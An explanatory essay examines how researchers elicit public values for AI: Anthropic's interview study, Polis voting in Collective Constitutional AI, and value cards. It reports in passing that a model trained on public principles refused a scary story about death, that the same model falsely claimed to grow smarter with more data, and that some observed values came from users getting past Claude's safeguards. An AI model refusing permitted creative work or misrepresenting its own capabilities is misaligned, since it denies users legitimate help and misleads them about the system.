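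The study describes values that the AI expressed, so it doesn't tell a developer what people want. If Claude often stresses clarity, its users may have asked for clarity, or Anthropic may have trained Claude to provide it. The study is still good evidence that the method can find values nobody would have listed in advance, which is its main advantage. The rare clusters included dominance and amorality, which the researchers thought probably came from conversations in which users had got around Claude's safeguards.

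Grounded Constitutional AI, a method published in January 2026, clusters the reasons people give for preferring one AI answer to another. A language model then turns the clusters into principles for a constitution. The method also adds general principles based on what people say they want from AI. An earlier method, Inverse Constitutional AI, had a model guess why people preferred one answer to another. Using people's own reasons removes that guess, but somebody still has to decide how many clusters to form and which principles to keep.

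### How Anthropic interviewed 81,000 people

Anthropic Interviewer is a version of Claude that conducts 10- to 15-minute interviews. *Introducing Anthropic Interviewer* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a first test on 1,250 professionals, including 125 scientists and 125 people in creative jobs. Researchers set the goals, Claude drafted the questions, and the researchers edited them. Claude then interviewed each person, choosing follow-up questions as it went, and afterwards helped a researcher analyse the transcripts.

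Claude drafted the questions from instructions that included the researchers' hypotheses about each group. This weakens the claim that the categories come purely from the data, because questions written with a hypothesis in mind tend to produce answers about it. Anthropic published all 1,250 transcripts, so other researchers can check for this and try different categories.

For the larger study, Anthropic invited everyone with a Claude.ai account. According to the study's appendix, which Stancil quotes, 112,846 people did the interview, and Anthropic discarded about 32,000 of the interviews (29%) as "spammy, unserious, or extremely minimal". The last criterion, like Tamme and colleagues' 30-word minimum, disproportionately excludes terse people.

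According to the appendix, researchers also ran a clustering algorithm on the answers and based their categories on the clusters. They then used Claude to build classifiers, checked these by hand, and used them to sort every interview. Anthropic later recommended the same division of labour to users of Insights. Once the classifiers existed, the categories stopped changing, so from then on the method worked much like a fixed list. An unusual value that had not formed a visible cluster at the start would have had no category of its own later, however many people mentioned it.

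### Nine hopes, one per person

The classifier assigned each person one main hope. Anthropic reports nine categories of hope, and 1% of people did not express a hope. Anthropic also describes broader themes, and the nine categories seem to fit them as follows.

| Broader theme | Categories | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Making room for life | Life management (13.5%), time freedom (11.1%), financial independence (9.7%) | 34.3% |
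| Doing better work | Professional excellence (18.8%), entrepreneurship (8.7%) | 27.5% |
| Becoming a better person | Personal transformation (13.7%), learning and growth (8.4%) | 22.1% |
| Fixing the world | Societal transformation (9.4%) | 9.4% |
| Making things | Creative expression (5.6%) | 5.6% |

The most common hope in the list of nine is to do better at work, but in the broader grouping of the same interviews, it is to have more room for life outside work. Both descriptions are accurate. A journalist who read only the list of nine could write that people mainly want AI for their careers, while Anthropic concludes that people want to live better, not just work faster.

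Anthropic's conclusion relies partly on follow-up questions. Many people began by talking about productivity, but when the interviewer asked what this would make possible, they talked about their families or free time. A worker in Colombia said that AI had let them cook with their mother instead of finishing tasks. Interviews have an advantage here, because a one-line survey answer about efficiency would probably have been categorized under work.

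Even with these follow-ups, the categories mostly describe what people want AI to do for them, and people can want the same thing because of different values. Financial independence was most common in East Asia, at 15%. Only by reading the quotes did Anthropic's researchers find that people there often connected it to family duty. One Korean user wanted money to support their parents in retirement. That might count as benevolence or tradition in Schwartz's theory, but it shares a published category with passive income and escaping money problems.

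The one-hope rule also hides second choices. In *My interview with the Claude AI Interviewer* (austegard.com), a participant asked for a "co-brain" that would remember and connect their ideas, and for help with dishes, laundry and restocking the fridge. The interviewer said it would focus on the co-brain and never returned to the chores, so it had picked the main hope before the classifier saw the transcript. If the interviewer often chooses the more interesting of two wishes, household help will look less popular than it is.

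### Thirteen concerns and a long tail

The classifier could assign several categories of concern to each person. Unreliability was the most common (27%), followed by jobs and the economy (22%), human autonomy (22%), loss of thinking skills (16%), governance (15%), misinformation (14%), privacy (13%) and malicious use (13%). Loss of meaning and creativity, excessive restrictions, harm to wellbeing, and sycophancy (an AI agreeing too readily) were each at 11% or 12%, and existential risk was the least common at 7%. About 11% of people expressed no concern.

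These thirteen categories are the ones in Anthropic's chart. The text also mentions a "long tail" that the chart leaves out, including bias and discrimination (5%), intellectual property (4%), environmental costs (4%), harm to children and other vulnerable groups (3%), democracy (3%) and geopolitics (2%). In this sample, 5% is about 4,000 people, more than twice the number who answered the PRISM question.

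The thirteen percentages add up to 194, or about 1.9 concerns per person, but Anthropic reports an average of 2.3. This suggests that roughly one concern in six is missing from the chart. Anthropic names the largest omissions, but a developer who used the chart as a list of public concerns would have no entry for the environment or children.

The figures also depend on which part of the interview is given to the classifier. The chart is based on answers to a question about ways AI could develop that would be "contrary to your vision or what you value". For a separate analysis, Anthropic counted everyone who substantively discussed certain harms anywhere in the interview.

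| Harm | In answers about concerns | Anywhere in the interview |
|---|---|---|
| Unreliability | 27% | 37% |
| Loss of thinking skills | 16% | 17% |
| Emotional dependence (in the first count, all harm to wellbeing) | 11% | 12% |
| Job loss (in the first count, all economic concerns) | 22% | 18% |

The definitions differ somewhat between the two counts, most clearly for jobs. Even so, unreliability stands out with a gap of ten percentage points, or about 8,000 people, probably because people mention errors when they describe their experiences. Of those who discussed unreliability anywhere in the interview, 79% had encountered it themselves. An interviewee from austegard.com, asked about past experiences with AI, complained that Claude's memory feature makes "faulty inferences". When the interviewer later asked about concerns, the same person talked about censorship, sycophancy and commercial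 motives.

A developer who wants to know what people fear about the future of AI should probably use the 27%, while the 37% seems more useful for deciding what to fix now. Anthropic gives both figures, but readers who see only one could easily take it as the share of people who care about reliability.

### A wish for your own life

Only 9.4% of people wanted AI to transform society, for example by curing diseases or reducing poverty. The question may have lowered this number by asking people about their own lives. Anthropic's chart words the question as "If you could wave a magic wand, what would AI do for you?" In four transcripts that participants posted online, the interviewer introduced the interview as a conversation about AI's role in their lives and asked what they would choose if AI could help them with "anything in your life".

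All four asked for something for themselves. Besides the co-brain and the laundry, a software developer wanted help with research and planning for side projects (*anthropic research subject #80,508*). A visual effects artist with ADHD, in *Interview with Claude* (2025), wanted an assistant to keep track of their schedule and help with their career. A hobbyist game developer, in *what the ai*, wanted help with 3D modelling. None of them asked for a cure for cancer, but the question was about their own lives.

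At the end, the interviewer asked whether anything else was important about the role of chatbots "in your life or society". This time, all four talked about effects on other people. austegard.com predicted enormous economic and political consequences and wanted Claude to help retrain displaced workers. The software developer said that discussions of AI neglect mental health, and described a chatbot that had made a bad period worse. The game developer worried that sycophantic chatbots could contribute to psychosis, and the visual effects artist asked what would happen to a single mother in a data entry job.

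These transcripts fit the hypothesis that the wording lowered the 9.4% figure, but they are weak evidence. Four people who publish their interviews are not a representative sample. Most of their closing remarks were warnings, so they don't show that these people would have chosen a hope for society over a personal one. The interviewer had also asked some of them about the "larger hope" behind their wish, which gave them a chance to talk about society. The figure may also be low because many people want help with their own lives first.

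In Anthropic's Public Record, 48% of Americans chose curing diseases, but that result doesn't settle the question either. Respondents picked three hopes from a list instead of describing one, and they represented the general public rather than Claude users. Any of these differences could explain much of the gap. A direct test would ask a random half of a new sample about "your life" and the other half about "the world", then sort both sets of answers with the same classifier.

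The percentage also depends on where the category's boundary is drawn. Anthropic's example of societal transformation is a software engineer in Poland who hoped AI would help find a cure for their daughter's neural disorder. Someone who wanted AI to improve their own health would have gone under personal transformation. Both wishes are personal in the ordinary sense, and a different rule could have moved the engineer out of the 9.4%.

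If the classifier read only the answers to the question about concerns, it would have missed the developer's story about mental health and the game developer's worry about psychosis, since both came up in response to the closing question. Anthropic could easily check how often this happened by running the same classifier on answers to that question.

### Anthropic's caveats and its critics

Anthropic points out that its participants were active Claude users who already found AI useful enough to keep using it. The interviewer also asked about hopes before concerns, which may have led people to dwell on the positives or put less effort into later answers. The order matters for one of the study's main conclusions, that the same person usually has both hopes and fears about AI. For instance, people who valued emotional support from AI were three times as likely to worry about becoming dependent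 on it.

Anthropic replies that if the interview's structure had caused this pattern, it should be about equally strong for all five pairs of benefits and harms measured. Instead, the increase ranged from 1.6 to 3.0 times. Anthropic adds that many enthusiasts brought up the risks of the use they hoped for, although one might expect them to defend it.

This is a reasonable answer to the worry that people were just filling time near the end, but it is less convincing about the wording of the question. The interviewer asked what would be contrary to a person's own vision, so someone who had just described AI as a source of comfort could easily think of dependence, while someone who hoped to start a business had less reason to think of people losing their jobs. The wording alone could therefore make some pairs much stronger than others, and the economic pair was the weakest. Anthropic's reply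 also covers only how hopes and fears go together, not whether the wording affected the size of each category.

Some qualitative researchers object to using an AI as the interviewer. Cotter, De and Kumar (2026) argue in *Qualitative Researchers Point Out The Limitations of AI’s Contributions* that an AI has no life experience and can't reflect on how its own assumptions affect a conversation. In their view, what people choose to share also depends partly on who is asking. Someone who grew up poor may talk about debt more openly with an interviewer from a similar background. They add that Anthropic did not disclose the prompts or hypotheses behind the follow-up questions in the large study.

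Anthropic hasn't published the prompts, which is the most concrete problem for anyone who wants to use the categories. In the follow-ups, the interviewer moved many people from talking about work to talking about family, and pursued the co-brain instead of the laundry. Without the prompts, outsiders can't tell how much of this came from the participants. Anthropic could fix this by publishing them.

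The evidence that people are more open with an AI interviewer is more mixed. In the appendix, as quoted by Stancil, Anthropic says people shared grief, money problems and mental health crises that its human researchers rarely hear about. It suggests that admitting such things to a machine has few social consequences. That seems plausible, but the study had no comparison group interviewed by humans, and people who dislike talking to an AI probably never started the interview.

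Stancil worries instead about what the researchers learn. World Bank fieldworkers stayed in poor communities, and some said the work had changed how they saw their own countries. He doubts that someone who reads an AI's summary of thousands of interviews will understand people in the same way. His point suggests that the people choosing category names should read many full transcripts first, as Anthropic's researchers did with quotes when they noticed the theme of family duty. It doesn't show that Anthropic's percentages are wrong.

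### Sorting the same interviews again

Anthropic still has the transcripts, so its researchers can use them to answer new questions. They could not do this with a fixed-option survey that had left those questions out. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people told us about the economics of AI* (2026) returned to the transcripts to study work and income. Claude inferred people's occupations and whether they thought their own jobs were at risk. People in the quarter of jobs where Claude does the largest share of tasks mentioned this risk three times as often as people in the bottom quarter.

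But this method only captures people who happened to mention the subject. The researchers could infer career stage for only about half of the participants, and 42% gave no clear indication of whether AI had made them more productive. Anthropic therefore recommends confirming the results with surveys that ask about these topics directly.

The new analysis also required choices about rating scales. Claude rated each person's productivity from 1 to 7, where 1 meant less productive, 2 meant no change, and 3 to 7 meant increasingly large gains. The average was 5.1, which Anthropic describes as "substantially more productive". Claude rated speed on a scale with "no change" in the middle, at 4. A reader who assumed the productivity scale worked the same way would misread 5.1 as only slightly above no change.

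Anthropic may also compare what people say with what they do. In the earlier test, 65% of professionals said AI mainly worked alongside them, but only 47% of tasks in a sample of Claude usage fitted that description. The usage sample was separate from the interviews, so the gap doesn't prove that people misjudge their own behaviour. For interviews completed after 23 March 2026, Anthropic's privacy terms allow it to combine people's answers with aggregated summaries of their own Claude use, which should make such comparisons more reliable.

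The interviewer sometimes summarised what a participant had said and asked "Does that sound right?", as a few of the posted transcripts show. This let participants correct its summaries, but not the categories, which the classifiers assigned only after the interviews had ended.

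## Let participants write the statements and vote on them

Organisers of online deliberations let participants sort the values instead of relying on a theory or software. Participants write short statements about how an AI should behave and vote on each other's statements, and those with the broadest support become the list of values. In principle, researchers then need no codebook to decide whether a request to respect someone's faith counts as tradition or politeness, because participants vote on the request in its writer's own words.

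Voting also helps reveal values that people hold but don't think to write down, as may have happened with privacy in the PRISM answers. If one person writes a statement about privacy, everyone else can vote on it, and the votes show how many agree.

Participants may also know things that researchers don't. The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), an organisation that works on public input into AI, ran such a vote with people returning to society after long prison sentences. CIP's *Community Models* explains that parole departments employ therapists who can pass on what their clients tell them, so these participants wanted an AI that put legal advice ahead of contact with a parole officer. A panel of AI experts would probably not have thought of that rule, and Schwartz's ten values are too broad to express it.

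### How Polis groups people by their votes

Most of these projects use Polis, open-source software that dates from 2012. Its makers want to move "agenda-setting power" from a survey's organisers to its participants, as Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021) write in *Polis*. The organiser poses a question and adds a few seed statements so the first participants have something to vote on. Participants see one statement at a time and choose "agree", "disagree" or "pass". They can add their own statements but can't reply to anyone else's.

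In 2015, nearly 2,000 people in Taiwan used Polis to discuss whether Uber should be legal. Uber's opponents tended to reject the statement that taxi drivers have bad manners, but they didn't dispute that taxi services could improve. Both sides also wanted drivers to carry insurance. Small and colleagues argue that a poll with fixed questions could easily have missed this agreement. That seems right, because a pollster who asked only about manners would have found a split and had no reason to try the wording that both sides accepted.

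The software groups participants by their votes alone and makes no use of the text of the statements.

1. It builds a table with one row per person and one column per statement, and records agree as +1, disagree as −1 and pass as 0. Most cells are empty because few people vote on everything. The software fills each empty cell with the average vote on that statement. If 60 people agree, 20 disagree and 20 pass, everyone who never saw the statement gets 0.4. People with fewer than seven votes drop out.
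2. Principal components analysis reduces the columns to two. It finds the pattern of voting on which participants differ most, then the next largest pattern that is unrelated to it. Each person's scores on these two patterns give them a position on a map.
3. People who voted on few statements would all end up near the middle of the map, because most of their cells contain averages. The software moves them outwards by a factor of √(all statements / statements voted on). For someone who voted on 38 of 275 statements, the factor is about 2.7.
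4. The software runs k-means, the clustering algorithm from the previous section, on the map. It tries two, three, four and five groups, and keeps the number that separates people best.

The map leaves out a lot. In the Uber discussion, its two dimensions captured about 28% of the variation in votes.

Gelauff (2026), in *It Takes Three to Converse*, analysed 119 Polis conversations with at least 100 participants each. He counts the limit of two to five groups among the developers' choices that restrict what a conversation can show. A population with no real divisions would still appear as two groups. Gelauff also found that outsiders can't reproduce the reported groups from the votes, because the software starts each new calculation from the results of the last one. He suggests that organisers run their own analysis once voting has closed.

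### A constitution from 1,002 Americans

Collective Constitutional AI was the first full trial of this approach on a language model. Anthropic and CIP ran it in 2023 and published the paper in 2024. Huang and colleagues recruited a sample of 1,002 US adults that matched the population by age, gender, income and region, but not by race, which the survey company's tools didn't cover. On the web page, they asked participants to "Help us pick rules for our AI chatbot!"

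Participants had to say they had read news about generative AI in the past four months and discussed it with friends or family in the past month. Huang and colleagues thought this would not bias the sample too much, since 58% of Americans had heard of or used ChatGPT by March 2023. But far more people had heard of ChatGPT than had recently read about and discussed generative AI, so the screening probably excluded well over 42% of the public. It may also have excluded many of the people who found AI confusing or irrelevant, whose views on what a chatbot should be like could easily have differed.

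Participants had to vote on 30 statements before adding any of their own. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, or about 38 per participant. The published average of 34 comes from dividing the votes by the number of statements, not participants. Moderators kept 275 statements. The researchers took those with the broadest support until they had 95 distinct ideas, then merged and reworded these into 75 principles.

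Anthropic's post about the trial lists the decisions its team considered subjective. Huang and colleagues note that researchers typically leave such decisions "undisclosed or under-discussed". The table below covers the decisions made before training.

| Decision | What they did | Their reason |
|---|---|---|
| Whom to ask | Sampled US adults instead of advertising or going through AI affinity groups | A reasonable and manageable first step |
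| Screening | Required some familiarity with generative AI | People in the pilots were confused and went off topic |
| Platform | Chose Polis and dropped a prototype built on a rival, All Our Ideas | Both organisations had worked with the Polis team |
| Seed statements | Wrote 21, seven of them inspired by Anthropic's constitution | Without examples, pilot participants proposed rules that were out of scope |
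| Moderation | CIP alone decided what to remove | It applied criteria set in advance |
| Duplicates | Removed them | Repetition would give some ideas extra weight |
| Similar statements | Combined them | The result would resemble a constitution that had already worked in training |
| Wording | Turned statements into instructions for comparing two answers | The training method normally uses that format |

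They generally defend their approach by saying that they limited their own influence where they could. They selected statements by a numerical rule, had two or three people make the manual decisions independently, and changed the wording as little as possible. They also published the votes, the code, and the data before and after cleaning, which makes the trial much easier to check than most. Many of the problems below are visible only because this material is public.

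### What the moderators removed

CIP's moderators removed 852 statements, or 76%. These were hateful, nonsensical, duplicate, irrelevant, badly phrased or technically infeasible, or were about a product's capabilities rather than its values. Huang and colleagues give examples but no count for each reason, so readers can't tell whether the 852 were mostly duplicates or included many separate ideas.

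Moderators removed the statement "The AI should report illegal activity" on the grounds that a model couldn't report anything. But the statement expresses a clear value, that an AI has duties to the public as well as to its user. The final constitution has principles against encouraging or assisting crime, but none about reporting it. The moderators' reason also depends on the product. A model with access to an email account could report a crime, so moderators working on such a model would have to allow the statement.

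They also removed a proposal to ban people with criminal records from using AI. Many people would find that rule unfair, but it is a view about who should have access to a powerful technology, and the other participants could have voted it down.

These are coding omissions, and anyone can reverse them because the raw statements are public. The moderators also kept some statements by rewriting them. They changed "Never sexually harass" to "The AI should never sexually harass users", and a version of it was included in the constitution.

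### How much agreement a statement needed

The researchers ranked statements by group-aware consensus, which multiplies the estimated share of people who agree in each opinion group:

consensus = share in group 1 × share in group 2 × …

share = (agree votes in the group + 1) / (all votes in the group + 2)

The added 1 and 2 pull the estimate towards one half when there are few votes. If only four people in each of two groups have voted on a statement and all eight agree, the statement scores (5/6)² = 0.694. With hundreds of votes, the correction has little effect. A pass counts as a vote, so someone who is unsure lowers the score as much as someone who disagrees.

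The researchers based the length of the public's constitution on Anthropic's own. They counted 95 ideas in Anthropic's constitution and took the highest-scoring public statements until they had the same number, because they thought training was more likely to succeed with a constitution of similar length and density. This made the lowest included score 0.723, which nobody had picked in advance.

Many statements scored close to the cut-off of 0.723. Scores ranged from 0.04 to 0.96, with a median of 0.70. Judging by the published table of merged statements, roughly 110 of the 275 went into the final principles. Lowering the cut-off to the median would have admitted about 25 more.

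The number of groups also affects how hard it is to pass, because every additional group multiplies the score by another number below 1.

| Opinion groups | Score with 88% agreement in every group | Agreement needed in every group to reach 0.723 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.774 (passes) | 85.0% |
| 3 | 0.681 (fails) | 89.8% |
| 4 | 0.600 (fails) | 92.2% |
| 5 | 0.528 (fails) | 93.7% |

The software found two groups in this trial. If it had found three, all the statements would have scored lower, but the cut-off would have fallen too, because the researchers would still have stopped at 95 ideas. A third group would therefore have affected the constitution only by changing their ranking. In a project with a fixed cut-off score, a third group could remove a large part of the list.

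The score gives small groups as much weight as large ones. Suppose 95% of a 900-person group and 70% of a 100-person group agree with a statement. It scores 0.95 × 0.70 = 0.665, below the 0.723 cutoff, and fails even though 92.5% of all participants support it. A statement with 86% support in both groups scores 0.740 and passes. Any group in which fewer than 72.3% agree can block a statement by itself, because the other group's share can't exceed 1.

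*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), a legal paper, describes the process as a kind of majority rule. Statements needed more support than that implies, but the worry about minorities is justified, because a small group can block a principle but can't get one adopted on its own. If all of the 100 people and 20% of the 900 want an AI to respect religious practice, the statement scores 0.20. Ranking by total support would serve minorities no better. *Representation with Incomplete Votes* (2022) points out that if 51% of participants agree with one set of statements and 49% with another, only the first set appears at the top. Other selection rules guarantee representation for minorities that are large enough.

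### Merging and rewording

Three people independently looked for statements that repeated one another and settled their differences by discussion. Huang and colleagues print the results in a table with 16 labels, including "Lawfulness", "Avoiding harms" and "Humans > AI". These labels work much like codes, so the researchers ended up with a small inductive codebook. It had less influence than PRISM's codebook because participants' votes had already determined which statements were included, but it still determined how many principles each subject received.

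Three statements about racism, sexism and discrimination became one principle. About a dozen statements about reliability and honesty became eight, with separate principles for telling the truth, avoiding misinformation, admitting flaws and staying silent when unsure. If training draws on all principles equally, reliability and honesty get about eight times as much weight as racism, sexism and discrimination. The researchers removed duplicates to stop repeated ideas from gaining extra weight, but they did so only in part. They also say they are unsure whether this was right, because keeping the duplicates would have better preserved what the majority thought.

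Nobody voted on the merged principles. A participant who agreed that an AI should not encourage racism may never have seen the statement about sexual preference that is now part of the same principle.

The statements were reworded to fit the training method. In Constitutional AI, a model picks which of two answers to a prompt better fits a principle, and these choices guide the training of the final model. "AI should be respectful" therefore became "Choose the response that is most respectful". That change is harmless, but others alter the meaning. The rule against sexual harassment, an absolute ban on something the AI might do, became an instruction to choose the answer that users are least likely to see as harassment. The new version depends on how users perceive the answer, and it only ranks one answer above another. The researchers considered leaving each statement intact inside a standard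 sentence, but decided to stay close to the style that had worked before.

Short statements are also easy to misapply without their authors to explain them. One principle is to choose the response that is "least scary". When the researchers asked the model trained on these principles for a very scary story about death, it declined, while the model trained on Anthropic's constitution wrote one. The participant who proposed the rule may have been thinking of a chatbot that threatens people, and probably did not object to scary fiction.

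### Where the seed statements went

Huang and colleagues think it unlikely that their 21 seed statements made a material difference. They argue that there were eventually 275 statements, and that only the first few voters were more likely to see the seeds. The way Polis chooses which statement to show next gives this some support. All else being equal, it gives a statement with no votes 81 times the weight of one with a great many, so new statements are soon shown to voters. But the seeds came first, and Small and colleagues warn that early statements collect a disproportionate number of votes.

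The appendix allows a rough check because it contains the seeds, the merged statements and the final principles. Nine seeds can be traced to the constitution by their wording, either alone or as part of a merged principle. The researchers had also marked some seeds as potentially controversial, and whether a seed was marked this way matters more than where it came from.

| Seed statements | Number | Reached the constitution |
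|---|---|---|
| Inspired by Anthropic's constitution, not marked controversial | 5 | 5 |
| Inspired by Anthropic's constitution, marked controversial | 2 | 0 |
| Other seeds, not marked controversial | 8 | 4 |
| Other seeds, marked controversial | 6 | 0 |
| Total | 21 | 9 |

Nine of the 21 seed statements (43%) passed, compared with roughly 40% of all statements. By this measure the seeds had no obvious advantage, which supports the researchers' claim. Participants also wrote statements similar to five of the nine, such as "AI should not encourage racism", which resembles the seed about racist and sexist remarks. Those five ideas would probably have reached the constitution without the seeds.

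The merged statements include no participant's version of the other four seeds, which cover threats and aggression, human rights, torture and slavery, and giving information without being confident in it. Three of these four came from Anthropic's constitution. Participants might have written similar statements if they hadn't seen the seeds. The instructions asked them to add a rule if they thought a good one was missing, so anyone who had just voted on torture had no reason to bring it up, and the moderators would have removed a repeat. The only way to find out whether the seeds made this difference is to give random halves of a sample different seeds and compare the two constitutions.

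The seeds also make the public seem slightly closer to Anthropic than it was. Huang and colleagues estimate that the two constitutions overlap on roughly 50% of concepts. Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* gives two examples of overlap. One is a principle about freedom, equality, fair treatment and discrimination that is nearly identical to the seventh seed, which the researchers had adapted from Anthropic's constitution. If 37 of the 75 principles overlap, leaving out the five that trace back to Anthropic-inspired seeds gives 32 of 70, or 46%, a small correction to an already rough figure.

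All eight seeds marked as controversial failed, including those on free speech, democracy and the needs of marginalised communities. Two others took opposite sides on whether the common good should come before individual liberty. Huang and colleagues present these two as examples of "conflicting public statements", but the researchers wrote both. The votes show that people disagreed about the question, but they don't show that any member of the public had raised it.

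### Agreement without discussion

The median statement in this trial drew broad agreement. By the researchers' index of polarisation, agree votes outnumbered disagree votes by about 75 percentage points. Huang and colleagues conclude that there is common ground on how AI should behave, and that public participation could bridge partisan divides.

Connor, a linguistic anthropologist, doubts that such results should be called "consensus". In *Computing consensus* (Connor, 2026), she argues that people traditionally reach consensus by talking to one another, whereas Polis finds patterns in votes they cast separately on individual statements. She quotes the leader of a Dutch civic association that stopped using Polis after one experiment because the statements Polis had grouped together were unrelated in substance.

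That complaint is weaker here, because all the statements were about one chatbot's behaviour and the researchers needed a list more than a joint position. Connor's wider point is still a good one, since participants never had to explain a statement, defend it or hear about its downsides. Huang and colleagues themselves say that deliberation could produce a more reflective result, and that people may agree on a principle but disagree about how to apply it.

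The selection rule probably makes this worse. Rejecting any statement that one group dislikes favours statements that nobody could dislike, and the constitution includes instructions to prefer the response that is "most worthwhile", "most acceptable" or has "the most good qualities". The researchers also left the model to resolve conflicts between principles without guidance. One principle is openness "without filter", while others are courtesy in every scenario and choosing the least scary answer.

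### The model trained on the public's principles

Anthropic trained two small models that differed only in their constitution, one using Anthropic's principles and the other using the public's. The public's principles put more emphasis on impartiality and accessibility than Anthropic's did, and more often described what an AI should do rather than what it should avoid.

The models differed most clearly in social bias. The BBQ test uses questions that don't contain enough information to answer, to check whether a model relies on stereotypes. The public model was less biased in all nine areas, including age, nationality and religion, and especially for disability and physical appearance. On tests of knowledge and mathematics, the models scored within half a percentage point of each other.

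People who talked to both models found them about equally helpful. The paper also reports a barely significant gap of 22 points on a chess-style rating scale, which means people preferred one model about 53% of the time. The paper calls this score "harmlessness" in the text and "harmfulness" in the table, so it isn't clear which model did better.

On questions from opinion polls, the public model's answers were two to three points less similar to Americans' answers, whatever their political leaning. The researchers think this is because the model declined to give an opinion more often, in line with its principles about impartiality. A model that follows the public's rules for a chatbot may therefore give answers less like the public's.

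These results come from 2023 models that are now far out of date. They also don't show that the models followed their principles. Since everything else in the training was the same, the lower bias presumably came from the difference in constitutions, but nobody knows which principles were responsible. *C3AI* (2025) noted that nobody had yet investigated how closely a model trained this way follows a specific principle. Huang and colleagues also used the same training prompts for both models, which they call "likely a mistake" because some of the public's principles may have had no relevant prompts.

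Some of the models' answers suggest that the principles had an effect, but not all of these answers are reassuring. When asked whether the moon landing was fake, the public model explained the evidence, while the other model said it had no view. Another of the public's principles favours answers that show learning from mistakes. When asked whether it could learn new things, the public model said "Absolutely!" and claimed to become smarter with more data, while the other model correctly said that its knowledge was fixed after training. The principle about learning from mistakes seems to have overridden several principles about honesty.

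### What has happened since

In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude. Abiri (2026), in *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, objects that the constitution "makes no reference to the experiment" and applies none of its lessons, although Anthropic had shown that public input was feasible and led to different principles. *Living constitutions* (November 2026) names the philosopher Amanda Askell as the constitution's primary author and says she drew on the understanding of AI researchers who had worked with Claude.

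Neither account gives any sign that the public's principles shaped the new document. Abiri's claim that it contains none of the experiment's lessons is harder to establish. Askell helped with the training and evaluation in 2023, so she knew the experiment well, and the new constitution may share values with the public's list for unrelated reasons. The format has also changed to a long document that explains why Claude should behave in certain ways, and 75 one-line instructions for comparing answers would not fit into it easily. A public process meant to influence such a document would need to collect people's reasons, but Polis records only short statements and votes.

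CIP used Polis and group-aware consensus again for Community Models, working with several communities, including Sri Lankan journalists, Nigerian digital influencers and the former prisoners mentioned earlier. It had an existing model draft each answer, check the draft against the community's constitution and revise it, instead of training a new model. These three groups completed their constitutions, but their members made little use of the chatbots afterwards. CIP concludes that people can already get what they want from a personal assistant by telling it directly, and that collective rules are more useful for systems that individuals can't control, such as an AI tutor for a whole school district.

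CIP also found that people often name abstract values before concrete needs. Agreeing that an AI should "be fair" is much easier than saying what that means in a particular answer. CIP recommends starting with specific cases where current models fail. Huang and colleagues had suggested giving participants templates, categories or more specific questions to make their principles more precise. In CoVal, a later dataset, people give their values in a defined format from the start.

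## Ask for values in a defined format

Participants in Collective Constitutional AI proposed that an AI should be fun, should not give advice, and should always do the right thing. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, doubt that all of these are values. Some sound more like policies or vague aspirations, and two people who vote for the same statement may mean different things by it.

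To ask for values in a defined format, researchers decide what counts as a value before a study starts and then ask people for that. A free answer can mix a campaign slogan, a rule, a recent annoyance with a chatbot and something the person has cared about for years. A coder who reads the answer later has to guess which is which, but an interviewer can ask, and the person can correct the interviewer's interpretation.

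*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) points out that someone who writes a slogan such as "Family Values" may be showing loyalty to a political side or summing up a detailed view about child welfare. The paper adds that loosely worded text also gives a model poor guidance. A model told to be helpful could decide that a student with a take-home exam needs the answers, a refusal, or an explanation of the concepts. The paper compares a format for values to a grammar, which restricts how people express themselves but leaves open what they say.

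### From an opinion to a value card

Klingefjord and colleagues follow the philosopher Charles Taylor in defining values as criteria that people use in choosing and that are "not merely instrumental". For example, someone looking for a restaurant where they can reconnect with an old friend needs one that is open and that is intimate enough for a real conversation. Only intimacy counts as a value here, because it reflects what the person cherishes.

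To make this definition usable in an interview, the researchers ask what people pay attention to when they choose. They then treat a value as a set of things that someone often attends to together in a certain kind of choice and considers part of living well. A value card lists these things under a title and a short summary. In this format, "honesty" can become at least three values.

| Card | What the person pays attention to |
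|---|---|
| Epistemic humility | Doubts about their own claim; the difference between facts and speculation |
| Honest exchange | Precise wording; chances for the other person to share what they know |
| Embodied authenticity | Whether their words match their inner sense of truth, even when speaking is hard |

An interview like this might have separated the different wishes behind PRISM's 49% for truthfulness.

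In the trial, a chatbot built on GPT-4 asked participants how ChatGPT should respond to one of three deliberately divisive questions. The questions concerned a Christian girl considering an abortion, a parent whose ten-year-old refused to do homework, and what weapons the rioters at the US Capitol used on 6 January 2021.

People usually began with a goal, a rule or a slogan. The chatbot could then ask what they paid attention to when they acted on it, or what good the rule was meant to enable. If they had no answer, it could ask for a story from their own life or about someone they admired. It checked that they valued the things they named for their own sake, and then wrote the card. According to Klingefjord and colleagues, 97% of participants ended up with a card, including some who had started with "Abortion is murder".

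The researchers also had to decide when two people held the same value. The software compared each new card with a shared pool of existing cards, first using embeddings and then a language model. Two cards counted as the same only if people following them would pay attention to exactly the same things and each card's author would feel that the other card fully captured what they cared about. When the software found a match, the participant saw the existing card and said how well it represented them. Otherwise, the software added the new card to the pool.

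About 485 people completed a card and the pool ended up with 85 cards, so nearly six people shared each card on average. The procedure gives early participants extra influence, because the first person to express a value supplies the wording that later people see. But 95% of participants said afterwards that their merged card represented them well. Asking participants to judge the final categories is probably the best feature of the method, and neither the PRISM analysis nor Anthropic's large interview study included this step.

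### Voting on which value is wiser

A set of cards doesn't determine what a model should do when two values conflict. To resolve these conflicts, Klingefjord and colleagues asked which value is wiser in a particular context. They rejected popularity as the test because people's values improve with experience, and an average would lose what the most experienced had learned. They define one value as wiser than another if someone who learned to choose by it would no longer need the other. The wiser value might clarify what was important about the old one, or balance it with something else that matters.

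Each participant read three short stories, written by GPT-4, about values close to their own, and said whether the person in each story had become wiser. In one story, somebody who had wanted to instil discipline realises that they actually wanted personal growth and a sense of achievement, and that curiosity can be a stronger motive for both. If a majority said the person had become wiser, the software drew an arrow from the old value to the new one. The researchers call the resulting network a moral graph.

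PageRank, an algorithm designed to rank web pages, then picks the winning values for each context by passing support along the arrows. If people consider A wiser than B, and D wiser than A, then D also benefits from the votes for A, which it wouldn't in a simple vote count.

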